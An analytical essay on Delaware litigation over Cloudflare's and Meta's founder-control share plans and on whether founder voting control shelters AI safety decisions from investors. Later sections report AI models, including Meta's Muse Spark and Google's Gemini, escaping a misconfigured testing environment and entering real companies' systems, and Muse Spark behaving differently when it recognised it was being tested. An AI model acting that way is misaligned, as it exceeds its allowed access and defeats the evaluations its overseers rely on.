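On paper, Cloudflare's committee had met every requirement of the new law. It had three members and its own lawyers and bankers, and met eighteen times in six months. Two members were friendly with Prince. One had attended his wedding and spent a Thanksgiving with his family, and the other had taught both founders at Harvard and stayed at Prince's house in Lisbon. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster of the Court of Chancery, which hears company disputes without a jury, still accepted the board's view that both were disinterested.

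Laster also rejected an argument that would have put the case outside the safe harbor. The law leaves courts free to block devices intended to prevent a change of control, and the plaintiffs said that keeping the founders from losing their majority was such a device. He found the wording ambiguous and decided that it refers to takeover defences and interference in elections, because a broader reading would let almost any plaintiff avoid the safe harbor by asking for an injunction.

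The committee failed on good faith. The evidence included the following:

- Committee members, founders and other directors used the messaging app Signal with automatic deletion, some of it after one day, although lawyers had warned that a lawsuit was likely.
- Notes from the committee's bankers mentioned a need to "figure out the narrative" and to make sure that the founders got something.
- One member used an AI chatbot to research only the benefits of founder control, and the committee then hired an expert, Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, who it knew favoured dual-class shares.
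- At a dinner in Lisbon, a member told Prince without authorisation that the committee would reach the terms he wanted. When its next offer fell short, Prince sent a series of angry late-night messages, called the member a liar and threatened to resign.

On 16 October Laster found a reasonable probability that the plaintiffs would prove the committee had not acted in good faith. The finding is preliminary, and a trial could reverse it. He issued the injunction because Cloudflare could still carry out the plan after a delay, but a court could not undo it once the shares had changed hands.

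Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and Steven Tian (2026), in *Cloudflare's appeal won't fix what's broken in Delaware's Chancery Court*, accused Laster of inventing a new test. The committee had hired Sonnenfeld as its expert, so he was defending his own client, but the legal argument is serious. In a 2006 case about Disney, the Delaware Supreme Court described bad faith as "intentional dereliction of duty" and held that gross negligence alone does not amount to it. A judge applying that test would ask whether each director knowingly did wrong, and a chief executive's temper or the use of Signal would prove very little. Sonnenfeld and Tian add that the legislature changed the law to make courts defer more to independent directors.

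The opposite argument is that the safe harbor gives a company a great deal in return for the committee's approval. If a committee decides at the start to give the founder what he wants and then holds eighteen meetings to create a record, the court has no bargaining to defer to. A test that requires proof of conscious wrongdoing would catch very few such committees, particularly if they delete their messages.

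Laster thought the question important enough to certify an immediate appeal on 3 November. According to Mayer Brown's *Cloudflare* (2026), the Delaware Supreme Court must decide whether the Disney test still applies under the 2025 law, and whether judges should assess good faith for the committee as a whole or for each director individually. Cloudflare has asked the court to revive its plan in an expedited appeal. The court had not ruled by late November.

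### The suits against Meta

Two pension funds of a steamfitters' union and two individual investors filed the first suit on 27 October, on behalf of Meta's Class A shareholders. Nine more followed, according to Fakti's *Meta Blocks Zuckerberg’s Billion-Dollar Scheme*, which relays a Bloomberg report. The lead plaintiffs now include the California State Teachers' Retirement System and the Danish pension company PFA.

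The first complaint accuses Zuckerberg of breaching his duties as controlling shareholder and all twelve directors of approving unfair terms. It claims he "bullied" the committee by threatening to block any new voting shares and to leave California. It also claims the committee's members were not independent of him and mentions that Xu gave at least $2 million to a political committee opposing the tax.

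The donation is weak evidence on its own. It shows that Xu agreed with Zuckerberg about Proposition 40. With a fortune of about $1.7 billion, Xu may have had to pay the tax himself, but the share plan did not affect his tax bill. A wedding, a Thanksgiving and several stays at the founder's houses did not disqualify Cloudflare's directors, so a political donation is unlikely to disqualify Xu. The plaintiffs might do better if they found a business or financial tie that the board had overlooked.

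They have a stronger case on good faith, although the public evidence is mixed. Unlike Cloudflare's committee, Meta's resisted for months. It proposed restrictions that Zuckerberg hated, called his request excessive and talked about resigning, which does not fit a committee that had agreed from the start to please him. But it then settled within about two weeks of the dinner where he announced the sale of his house, and accepted a plan with none of the sunset clauses it had asked for.

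These facts could support a finding that the committee gave in to pressure. But the directors may still have acted in good faith if they put up real resistance first and honestly believed that losing Zuckerberg's full-time leadership or a source of AI funding would be worse for the company. Nobody outside the case has seen the committee members' private messages, and at Cloudflare such messages were much of the damaging evidence. The account so far comes mainly from Meta's filing, which its lawyers wrote expecting a challenge.

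The Cloudflare appeal will affect how much the plaintiffs have to prove. If the Disney test applies to each director separately, they will probably need evidence that at least two of the three knowingly disregarded their duties. If the court upholds Laster's approach, they can rely on the conduct of the committee as a whole. If the plaintiffs succeed, the plan loses the safe harbor and Meta has to defend it as entirely fair.

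Meta says that the new shares would give it more ways to pay for AI and that the plan would continue "the founder-led model that has driven the company's success since its inception". It intends to defend the plan and wants a quick final decision. It can point out that Zuckerberg already has control, so outsiders would lose no current power. The plaintiffs answer that without the new shares he would have to choose between selling his shares and keeping control, and that this choice would eventually protect them. He is in his early forties, so whether he has to make that choice could matter for decades.

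### The trial and the delayed share sale

Meta first asked for a full trial before 19 January. Rutz (2026) reported in *Meta Share Plan Fight Gets January Injunction Hearing* that the court refused on 4 November and scheduled a preliminary injunction hearing for early January. Meta would have faced the same test that Cloudflare had just failed. Under that test, the plaintiffs need to show only a reasonable probability of winning.

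Two weeks later, in a court filing on 18 November, Meta avoided that risk by promising not to issue any Class C shares before or during the trial, which is due to run from 19 to 23 April 2027. The promise needs the court's approval. The charter amendment that creates the class could still take effect on 19 January, but the class would have no shares.

The delay affects Meta's AI funding as well as Zuckerberg. CNA reported on 23 November that Meta had planned to sell up to $60 billion of stock gradually on the open market, possibly from the first quarter of 2027, but does not expect to begin until Class C shares are trading. The full $60 billion equals about five months of capital expenditure at the 2026 rate.

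Meta can manage without the money for a while because it has large cash reserves and can still sell Class A shares or borrow. If it wins in April, it may lose only a few months. A loss would put it back where the committee started, with an expensive AI programme and a controlling shareholder who does not want to be diluted. Zuckerberg would then have to accept a smaller share of the votes, agree to terms like the ones he refused in June, or let Meta raise less money.

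## Whether founder control shelters safety decisions from investors

If Meta wins the lawsuit over its non-voting shares, Zuckerberg could keep his majority for decades. Some people who worry about dangerous AI might welcome that. A chief executive whom investors can remove may hesitate to delay a model or restrict who uses it, while a founder with most of the votes can do both and ignore the complaints. Page made a general version of this argument in 2004, when he wrote that the dual-class structure would help Google meet its responsibility to the world. Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

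- Some safety measures cost a company profit or time.
- Outside investors would punish the company for taking them.
- The founder wants to take them.
- Voting control lets the founder hold firm when investors object.

The claim that a founder can hold firm against investors is the easiest to accept. Zuckerberg kept funding the metaverse while Meta's shares fell by more than 60 per cent, and he could presumably have protected a safety programme in the same way. There is much less evidence for the other three claims.

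### A small stake makes both caution and carelessness cheap

Suppose that a safety measure costs the company C dollars now and saves it A dollars later in lawsuits, fines and lost customers. Investors who care only about returns will support it if A is larger than C. If C is larger they will oppose it, but a founder who owns a fraction s of the company, and who would give b dollars of his own money to prevent the harm, will still go ahead when

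b > s × (C − A), that is, when C − A < b / s.

If preventing some harm is worth $500 million to Zuckerberg, he will accept a net cost to Meta of up to about $3.7 billion, because other shareholders would bear most of it.

Because Mark Zuckerberg owns a small share of Meta's stock relative to his votes, he bears only a small part of any loss that carelessness causes the company. Critics of small founder stakes make the same point about vanity projects. If he badly wants to be first to market, he may skip a precaution that would have saved Meta money. Harm to people outside the company affects his decision only if they sue, if customers leave, or if he cares about them. The argument that founder control shelters safety decisions therefore depends heavily on what the particular founder wants.

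Investors also have some reason to want precautions, because harm caused by a company's products can cost the company a lot. The $9.9 billion that Meta set aside in 2026 to settle with state attorneys general over teenagers' mental health cost Zuckerberg about $1.3 billion and other shareholders the rest. But such bills arrive years after the decisions that caused them, so an investor who plans to sell next year may not care about them.

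### Meta's delay of Muse

On 15 September 2026, Zuckerberg posted on X that Meta had delayed shipping Muse for several months to focus on safety and security (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). People in the industry were debating whether to slow down together until safety research caught up. Zuckerberg implied that a joint slowdown was unnecessary because each developer could slow down by itself. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," he wrote.

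ETV Bharat calls Muse a model, but Zuckerberg most likely meant the personal agent that Meta launched that month, because the Muse Spark model had been available since April. Alexandr Wang still described personal agents as an upcoming product in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026), published on 2 September.

The delay probably hurt Meta, which was trying to keep up with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. All three announced models in the week of the Axios article. But Meta probably lost little immediate revenue, because it still earns very little outside advertising and each new user of the agent needs expensive computing power. Meta also kept releasing models while the agent was delayed.

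Outsiders cannot check how much of the delay was for safety. Zuckerberg did not say when Meta had first planned to launch, what problem it had found or what it changed. Meta had postponed another model, Behemoth, in 2025 because it was not good enough. The summer of 2026 was also an awkward time to launch software that acts on people's behalf, because AI models from several developers, including Meta, had just broken into other companies' systems during tests.

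Zuckerberg's explanation for the delay does not support the argument that his control sheltered the decision from investors. In the full post, which ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026) reproduced, he wrote that people would not use agents that ignored their wishes, that developers faced significant liability for harm, and that the delay was right "for people and for us". He did not claim to have resisted investors. If he was right, the delay was good business, and investors with the power to replace him should have wanted it too. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia without super-voting shares, made a similar point at a conference, saying that companies should not release products they are not confident are safe and that market pressure would hold them to account.

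If investors first heard of the delay from this post, they could not have objected to it while it lasted. Meta's shares fell in July, but the commentary on that fall was about the cost of its AI products.

### Google's caution before ChatGPT

Google has an earlier and more costly example. By 2021 its researchers had built LaMDA, a conversational AI system, and two of them, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, wanted to release it to the public. Managers refused, saying it did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness, the Wall Street Journal reported in 2023. Both men left and founded a chatbot company, Character.AI. In 2024 Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion to license the company's technology and bring them back.

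After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google employees asked at a company meeting whether Google had missed an opportunity. According to CNBC, Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of AI research, answered that Google had to be more careful than a start-up because people trusted Google's answers and a mistake would do more damage to its reputation. Their concern about accuracy also applied to Google's search business. A board that answered to ordinary investors could have been just as cautious, and no investor is widely known to have demanded a Google chatbot before ChatGPT.

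When investors did react, they sold Alphabet's shares over the hurried release of Bard, although fear of competition from Microsoft probably caused part of the fall in price.

Google stopped being cautious once a competitor had a popular product. Page and Brin were advising on strategy by then, and nobody has reported that they tried to keep the company moving slowly. In a 2025 memo, Brin asked the Gemini team for longer hours and fewer filters. The founders' votes could have protected Google's caution if the pressure had come mainly from investors, but Google feared losing users to OpenAI and Microsoft, which voting control can't prevent.

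Google was cautious again with Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September 2026. The company offered the American government access first and planned to collect testers' comments before a wider release, according to *Prepameten model umetne inteligence*, a Slovenian report relaying coverage from the news agency AFP. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote that deploying such capabilities safely required a gradual approach.

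A limited release delays sales, so this may be another cost that Google accepted for safety. But Anthropic, which has no founder with a majority of the votes, had already restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model to a small number of trusted organisations. Google also announced its limited release a day after Pichai and other executives signed voluntary safety commitments with President Trump. The government's interest is a more visible influence on the decision than anything Page or Brin did.

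### The security spending of 2017

The closest match to the whole argument is older and concerns social media. In November 2017, while Congress was investigating Russian use of Facebook during the 2016 election, Zuckerberg told investors on an earnings call that new spending on security would significantly reduce profitability. He said protecting the community was more important than maximising profits. Facebook forecast that expenses would grow by 45 to 60 per cent in 2018.

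The shares fell only about 2 per cent the next day. In July 2018 they fell 19 per cent in a day, after the company warned of slower growth and lower profit margins. This was apparently the fall that Zuckerberg later linked partly to his news feed changes. He did not reverse either policy, and Facebook's operating margin fell from 50 per cent in 2017 to 45 per cent in 2018.

This case supports the argument better than the Muse delay does, because Zuckerberg announced the cost in advance, investors could react, and he kept going. But the forecast also covered video programmes and long-term research, and the company gave several other reasons for its slower growth, so nobody can tell how much of the July fall in the share price was a response to safety spending. Congress was also threatening Facebook, so a chief executive with ordinary shares might have spent the money too.

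Shareholders did not campaign against the security spending either. Their loudest complaint in 2018 was that Facebook had done too little about privacy and election interference. Partly for that reason, several public pension funds backed a proposal to replace Zuckerberg as chairman, which his votes defeated in 2019. In that dispute, his control protected him from investors who wanted more oversight.

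### Decisions to take fewer precautions

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document that set out what its chatbots could say. The rules allowed the chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passage after Reuters asked about it.

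Reuters, citing unnamed sources, also reported that Zuckerberg had scolded managers for launching chatbots too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions made them boring. These remarks do not show that he knew about the rules on children. If the account is accurate, though, he was pressing more cautious staff to accept fewer restrictions. His voting control would have secured his position whether he wanted fewer restrictions or more.

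About two weeks later, after journalists had embarrassed the company and a senator had opened an inquiry, Meta announced that it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers. Investors played a smaller part later, when about 21 per cent of the outside votes at the 2026 meeting supported a proposal for a data-protection assessment of Meta's chatbots. Most outside shareholders would not demand more safety work, but none had asked Meta to loosen the rules.

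Both companies also moved safety staff. The Information reported that in November 2023 Meta broke up its Responsible AI team, which checked Meta's models for problems such as bias, and sent most of the members to the group that builds generative AI products. The move may have made their advice more useful by bringing them closer to the products, but it also put them under the managers whose work they had to criticise.

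In September 2026, Google moved 90 people from Google DeepMind to Global Affairs, its lobbying and public policy division, according to *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), a Russian report based on Quartz. They test Gemini for risks including help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Some feared losing their independence and their access to the model's developers. Helen King, the vice-president who leads them, said that their work and access would stay the same, and Google said that combining its safety teams would give them more influence. There is no sign that investors asked for either reorganisation.

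Meta and Google made opposite decisions about the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI that the European Union published in July 2025. Signatories get a simpler way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and those developing the most capable models commit to assess severe risks and report serious incidents. Meta refused to sign. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law. Google signed, although its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that the rules could slow AI development in Europe.

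Founder control cannot explain why Google signed the EU's AI code of practice and Meta did not, since both companies have it. Nor does it explain why Google made and later dropped its weapons pledge. Microsoft and Amazon are more informative cases because investors can replace their boards. If investors punished safety commitments, those two companies should have been the most reluctant to sign, but both did. However, they also sell cloud services to European businesses, which gives them a commercial reason to sign that Meta mostly lacks. Meta's open-weight models would also have been harder to monitor after release.

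### Who can approve a dangerous model

In a frontier safety framework, a developer publishes its rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model shows them. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* lists Google's first framework, published in May 2024, and its latest, version 3.1, published in April 2026. Meta revised its framework the same month, on the day it released Muse Spark, according to its *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The table compares Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* with Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

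| | Meta, version 2 | Google, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment |
| Who approves a release | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
| Condition for releasing a dangerous model | Safeguards reduce the risk to that of a "moderate or lower" model | The remaining risk is acceptable |
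| The board's role | Oversight of product and regulatory compliance | Not specified, although "corporate governance bodies" review new versions |
| Outside experts | Where appropriate | Where required or appropriate |
| Stated role for the controlling founders | None in the rules on approval | None |

Meta is clearer about who decides whether to release a model. Its Chief AI Officer, Wang, and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign each model a risk level before Meta adds safeguards. After further tests, either may approve the release, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. A later passage requires the Chief AI Officer's approval for every release, so the director apparently cannot overrule him. Wang works for Zuckerberg, who hired him and can dismiss him. The approval rules do not prevent Zuckerberg from overruling Wang or require anyone to tell the board if he does.

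Google does not say who makes its safety decisions. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, complained that Google does not explain who can block a release, how staff escalate concerns or what happens when teams disagree. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Pichai has the final say or whether Page and Brin do.

Some of the rules would restrain a chief executive who followed them. If a model reaches Meta's "critical" level, the company cannot even continue developing it unless it has reduced the risk. Meta also promises to publish a report on each major release, with its test results and its reasons for going ahead. A founder who ignored a warning would have to publish a misleading report or admit that he had ignored it.

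Both companies also leave room for commercial judgment. Meta promises to protect the weights of a critical model as far as is "commercially practicable", and Google writes of "balancing safety with innovation". Google may also take account of what competitors have already released, though it makes no explicit allowance for investors' reactions. For example, it might estimate that a new model would lead to ten serious attacks if nothing like it existed, but only one if a rival already offered an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, because most attackers would use the rival's. Google could then refuse to release the model in the first case and release it with the same safeguards in the second. It also argues that some protections do little for society unless the whole industry adopts them.

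These rules are partly mandatory. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, or about two minutes of Meta's revenue. A developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. In August, Zuckerberg promised to let independent directors approve Meta's safety criteria. This would add a level of approval above Wang, but those directors need Zuckerberg's votes to be elected.

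In April, Meta applied its new framework to Muse Spark and reported that the model lacked the autonomous capability to pose a risk of escaping human control. The 28 April version of Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) concluded that the company's safeguards had cut catastrophic risks to acceptable levels. The model often recognised that it was being tested, and Meta found evidence in 3 of 20 evaluations that this had affected its behaviour, though it said none of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or the launch decision. Meta's staff made these judgments, and outside shareholders had no part in them.

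### When test models entered real companies

Both companies later had to decide how much to disclose about a failure in safety testing. Irregular, an outside firm that tests AI models' hacking abilities, had mistakenly left some test systems connected to the internet. Models that should have attacked simulated targets entered real companies' systems.

Meta's case became public first. The Information reported that a Meta model had entered another company's systems and made changes there. A Meta spokesperson confirmed the intrusion on 5 August, according to *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026). The spokesperson identified the model as Muse Spark and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Meta said it was investigating and promised a full retrospective once it had all the facts.

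Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, according to Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026). Irregular told Google in late July. Google informed the three companies and the federal authorities, but made no public statement until the Wall Street Journal asked about the intrusions in September, about seven weeks after Irregular told it. Google did not name the companies or the version of Gemini. Moon (2026), in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, also traced the failure to the testing partner's misconfiguration.

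Google argued that it did not need to disclose the intrusions because Gemini did no damage and stopped when it recognised that the systems were real. Heather Adkins, a vice-president of security engineering, said the model had "acted appropriately". Industry observers, however, called the intrusions a serious containment failure. Both views can be right, since a model can stop at a sensible moment after its testers have failed to contain it.

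Admitting such a failure publicly is a safety measure because other developers can then look for the same fault in their own tests, but it brings the company bad headlines and perhaps a lower share price. Meta and Google both spoke publicly only after journalists had the story, though they should have found disclosure easier than most companies if founder control sheltered safety decisions. In the week before Meta's confirmation, Anthropic had disclosed that its models entered three organisations.

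Anthropic is private and has no daily share price to protect, which may explain some of the difference. But if fear of the stock market kept Meta and Google quiet, their founders' voting control did not remove that fear. No report connects Zuckerberg, Page or Brin with either decision, so managers may just have wanted to avoid publicity, as companies usually do. The frameworks left them considerable freedom to do so. For example, Meta promises to update its safety report after a "major incident" but does not define the term.

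### Whether investors have pressed against safety

There is no documented case at Meta or Alphabet of a founder using his votes to reject investors' demands for less safety. Facebook's security spending comes closest, but the investors who spoke up about security wanted more of it. Investors in both companies have complained publicly about the metaverse, the cost of data centres and their lack of votes. In their AI proposals, they asked for more information about risks. Most outside shareholders voted against those proposals, which suggests they are more indifferent than hostile to safety work.

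Founder control could still protect safety decisions without an open fight with investors. A chief executive who fears for his job may drop an expensive safety plan before investors hear of it, while a founder might carry out the same plan. Outsiders would see no dispute in either case. If this happened often, companies with ordinary shares should take visibly fewer precautions than founder-controlled ones. Microsoft and Amazon, which have ordinary shares, both signed the European code, but this is only weak evidence against such a pattern, and no one has made a systematic comparison.

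The safety measures described here may also have cost too little for investors to object. Suppose Meta found a dangerous flaw and left $140 billion of new equipment idle for three months while it worked on a fix. If the equipment lasts seven years, depreciation alone would cost $5 billion, and Zuckerberg would bear about $670 million of that. Meta could reduce the loss by using some of the equipment for advertising, but investors would probably object to a pause on that scale, and Zuckerberg's votes would let him continue it.

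It is less clear that he would want to, since he has said that centralisation worries him more than any specific risk. In September he defended the Muse delay by arguing that safer products would win customers and avoid lawsuits, an argument that would also work at a company where every share had one vote.

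## Whether founder control removes the last external check

Zuckerberg's voting control would let him continue an expensive safety pause or refuse to start one. Critics of founder control worry about a refusal. They regard the shareholder vote as the last way outsiders can stop a chief executive, and at Meta and Alphabet it can no longer do so.

An external check here means someone outside management who can learn of a decision, object to it and penalize whoever made it. A journalist can expose a reckless release but cannot fine anyone, and a regulator with the power to fine cannot act on a failed test it never hears about. Timing also matters more for AI than for most products, because a developer cannot recall a model after publishing its weights. Founder voting control removes some of these checks, leaves others intact, and weakens a few that appear unaffected.

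### Shareholders and lenders

Founder voting control leaves outside shareholders' votes with almost no effect. Outside shareholders can still object, and about 85 per cent of the outside votes at Meta's 2026 meeting favoured equal voting rights, but the objection has no consequences for the directors. Shareholders also tend to learn of AI decisions late. Meta and Google acknowledged that their models had broken into other companies' systems only after journalists had the story.

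Shareholders can still sell their shares when a founder controls the vote. In 2022 a collapsing share price probably led Zuckerberg to cut Meta's budget, although he kept the project that investors disliked most. But share sales mainly discourage decisions that investors expect to lose money. If an investor sells because she thinks a model could help terrorists, somebody who expects the model to be profitable will buy her shares for nearly the same price.

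Lenders can refuse to lend, charge a higher rate or write conditions into a loan, and they have more reason than shareholders to dislike a gamble. Suppose a product has a 90 per cent chance of adding $200 billion to the value of a $1 trillion company and a 10 per cent chance of wiping the company out. Shareholders would gain $80 billion on average by going ahead. Lenders would receive no extra interest if the product succeeded but could lose most of their money if it failed.

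Meta's lenders have little influence over the company. Its net debt of about $30 billion, including leases, is less than 2 per cent of its market value, so Meta could repay its lenders after almost any accident it survived. Lenders would gain influence if Meta borrowed a large part of the hundreds of billions of dollars it expects to need for AI.

### Directors who need the founder's votes

Directors are better placed than shareholders to stop a dangerous model because they can demand information before a release and can dismiss the chief executive. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) calls board oversight necessary because no other body supervises senior managers' decisions.

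Meta's board has little practical power to dismiss Zuckerberg because his voting control would let him replace the directors, probably by written consent and without a meeting. Alphabet's board can dismiss Pichai unless Page and Brin both object.

A director can resign in protest, as the committee that negotiated Meta's non-voting shares considered doing. Resigning embarrasses the founder and warns others, but it also lets him fill the empty seat.

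Facebook's 2019 negotiations with the US Federal Trade Commission over a privacy scandal tested its board's independence. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Trial on Privacy Scandal Features Tech, Politics A-List* (2025) reports that Jeffrey Zients, a director at the time, later testified that the board was willing to pay billions of dollars but would not accept a settlement that held Zuckerberg personally responsible. Zients said the directors considered Zuckerberg essential to the business. They may have been right, but a board that cannot replace its chief executive has little reason to find out whether the company could manage without him.

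In 2022, a group of 15 investors urged Meta shareholders to vote against two directors, Peggy Alford and Marc Andreessen, because they thought the directors' lack of independence was weakening supervision of the company's managers (Fox Business, *Facebook's Meta institutional investors urge opposing re-election of two board members*). Both directors were up for re-election again in 2026.

Weak boards are common among AI developers, though. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers on whether a board-level risk committee oversees their safety decisions, and nine got 10 per cent or less. OpenAI scored 90 per cent because its board can reverse a decision. Google DeepMind got 10 per cent on a separate question, whether any body outside the board supervises safety, for mentioning "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without explaining whether they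 could overrule anyone.

### The duty of oversight and the privacy settlement

Directors of a Delaware company owe it a duty of oversight, called the Caremark duty after a 1996 case. They can breach it by failing to set up any system that reports serious legal and safety risks to them, or by consciously ignoring what the system reports. Matera (2026) explained in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that in both cases a shareholder has to prove bad faith, and that carelessness is not enough.

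In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court made directors' duty of oversight stricter for "mission-critical" risks in a case about contaminated ice cream. The board itself must monitor these risks and cannot leave them to managers. Many companies' charters excuse directors from paying damages for careless decisions, but The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) notes that these clauses do not cover oversight claims, which concern loyalty.

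Courts usually dismiss oversight claims quickly. The first to reach trial in Delaware was against Facebook's directors, according to The Irish Times' *Meta trial becomes test of board culpability over corporate scandals* (2025). In 2012 Facebook had settled an FTC complaint by accepting an order on how it handled users' privacy. Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, later obtained the personal data of up to 87 million users through another company's app. In 2019 Facebook paid $5 billion to settle the FTC's claim that it had violated the order.

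Shareholders had already sued in April 2018, alleging that the directors had failed to make Facebook comply with the order. They later added that the board had overpaid the FTC to protect Zuckerberg. They also accused him of selling shares while he had inside information. The defendants denied all the allegations. The trial began on 16 July 2025, and the two sides agreed to settle the next morning. They signed the final terms that November. The settlement was for $190 million, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025). A judge approved it in April 2026 without deciding whether anyone had broken the law.

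The shareholders had sought at least $7 billion and recovered less than 3 per cent of it. Insurers would cover at least part of the settlement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026). Because the shareholders had sued on the company's behalf, the money went to Meta, minus their lawyers' fees. Zuckerberg, who owns 13 per cent of Meta, therefore benefited from a payment that settled claims against him.

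The lawsuit had other consequences that Zuckerberg's votes could not prevent. The plaintiffs obtained more than 1.7 million documents, according to PPC Land's *Meta settles shareholder lawsuit for $190 million over privacy failures*, and questioned him under oath. Meta acknowledged that the suit was a significant factor in its appointment of several new independent directors. It also agreed to the changes listed in its *Corporate Governance Enhancements* (2025), none of which mentions AI. Zuckerberg lost his authority to decide whether a director had a conflict of interest, and a board committee now receives a quarterly summary of privacy complaints from whistleblowers.

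A founder can also use his position to weaken the courts' check on him. In March 2025 Delaware made it harder to challenge deals with controlling shareholders, after its governor had met representatives of Meta, Global Current News reported. The law did not address oversight claims, but it narrowed the internal records that shareholders can demand before they sue, and shareholders often find evidence of bad faith in such records. A controlling shareholder whose board agrees can move the company to another state. In 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court declined to apply the fairness test to TripAdvisor's move to Nevada, which its controlling shareholder's votes had approved.

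### Whether the duty could reach AI

No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk by May 2026 (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, 2026). A shareholder could easily argue that AI is mission-critical at Meta, which is spending about $140 billion on infrastructure this year. Proving bad faith would be harder. Meta has a safety framework, and its proxy statement describes the board's oversight of its AI strategy. Alphabet has a Risk and Compliance Committee, so a judge is unlikely to find that either board made no attempt to monitor AI.

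Ignored warnings are a more promising basis for a claim. Both companies now know that their models have entered other companies' systems during tests. If either board received such reports and did nothing, and a model later caused serious damage, shareholders could argue that the directors had consciously disregarded a danger. Matera adds that directors may have to act on signs that the monitoring system is failing. Meta's finding that Muse Spark sometimes behaves differently when it recognises a test might be such a sign. Officers owe a similar duty within their own areas, so a plaintiff might also sue the head of an AI division.

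The claim would be much stronger if the company had broken a law. An expert interviewed in Bloomberg Law's *Meta Trial Over Cambridge Analytica Scandal Tests Chancery Court* thought the FTC's fine may have been crucial to the privacy suit's survival. Delaware judges have been reluctant to treat an ordinary business risk that turned out badly as a failure of oversight, and AI law gives them few standards for judging such risks. Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* contrasts AI with financial reporting, where detailed rules give directors a minimum standard to meet.

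California has begun to provide an external check by requiring the largest AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks. If Meta released a model that its framework prohibited, it would break state law as well as a promise, and a director who had known and stayed silent would be in a worse legal position. A vaguer framework would reduce that risk, which gives company lawyers a reason to prefer one.

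Even a successful claim would come late. The privacy suit began after the data had left Facebook and took seven and a half years to settle. It also covered only Facebook's own losses. If a model injured a million people and the company never had to pay them, its shareholders would have no loss to recover.

### The Oversight Board

Meta created the Oversight Board, an outside body that began work in 2020, to review some of its decisions. The board's members, who are lawyers, academics and journalists, hear appeals about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta pays for the board through a trust, so the company cannot easily cut off members' salaries after an unwelcome ruling. Meta has promised to obey the board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law, but the board can only make recommendations on general policy.

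In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. That April, after the changes had taken effect, Meta's Oversight Board criticised the company for announcing them "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure". The equal-voting proposal that PRI reproduces quotes this criticism. The Oversight Board could not make Meta restore the programme.

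Meta's Oversight Board has influenced how the company labels AI-generated images and videos, because these appear as posts. It has no role in approving models. Meta could give it one, but Meta would decide what the board could see and whether its rulings were binding. The company could also keep the most important decisions from the board, as it did with fact-checking. A board that has power only over small questions can make the company look more accountable than it is.

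### Employees

Employees often know about a dangerous model before other potential critics do, and founders' voting control does not stop them from objecting or leaving. In 2018, protests by Google staff led the company to give up AI weapons work for seven years.

In July 2026 employees appealed over the speed of AI development in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The letter's power to slow development depends on whether enough signatories would refuse to work or leave, and whether the company could replace them. Meta offered some AI researchers nine-figure pay packages in 2025, which shows how much it would cost to lose such people. But an employee who leaves may have to give up shares she has not yet received.

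Employees can also use their leverage to protect a chief executive. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the directors resigned, and Altman returned within days. If Zuckerberg's staff believed that he was right and the safety experts were wrong, they would strengthen his position.

California's AI law protects employees from retaliation when they report catastrophic risks. This makes them a more useful source of information for the authorities, who can penalize a company in ways an employee cannot.

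### Governments

Governments can impose the largest costs, and a founder cannot outvote them. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reported that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $17 billion over ten years to settle American states' claims that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children. Meta denied the allegations, but the settlement requires it to limit teenagers to two hours a day by default and to hire an independent auditor with "expansive access to information and resources", who can speak directly to the state attorneys general.

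This auditor meets all three parts of the test better than any shareholder, because she can learn what Meta is doing and alert someone with the power to punish it. But her work covers children's safety on social media, not Meta's AI models. The settlement does not bind Alphabet, although some of its terms become stricter if Alphabet's YouTube and two other companies join.

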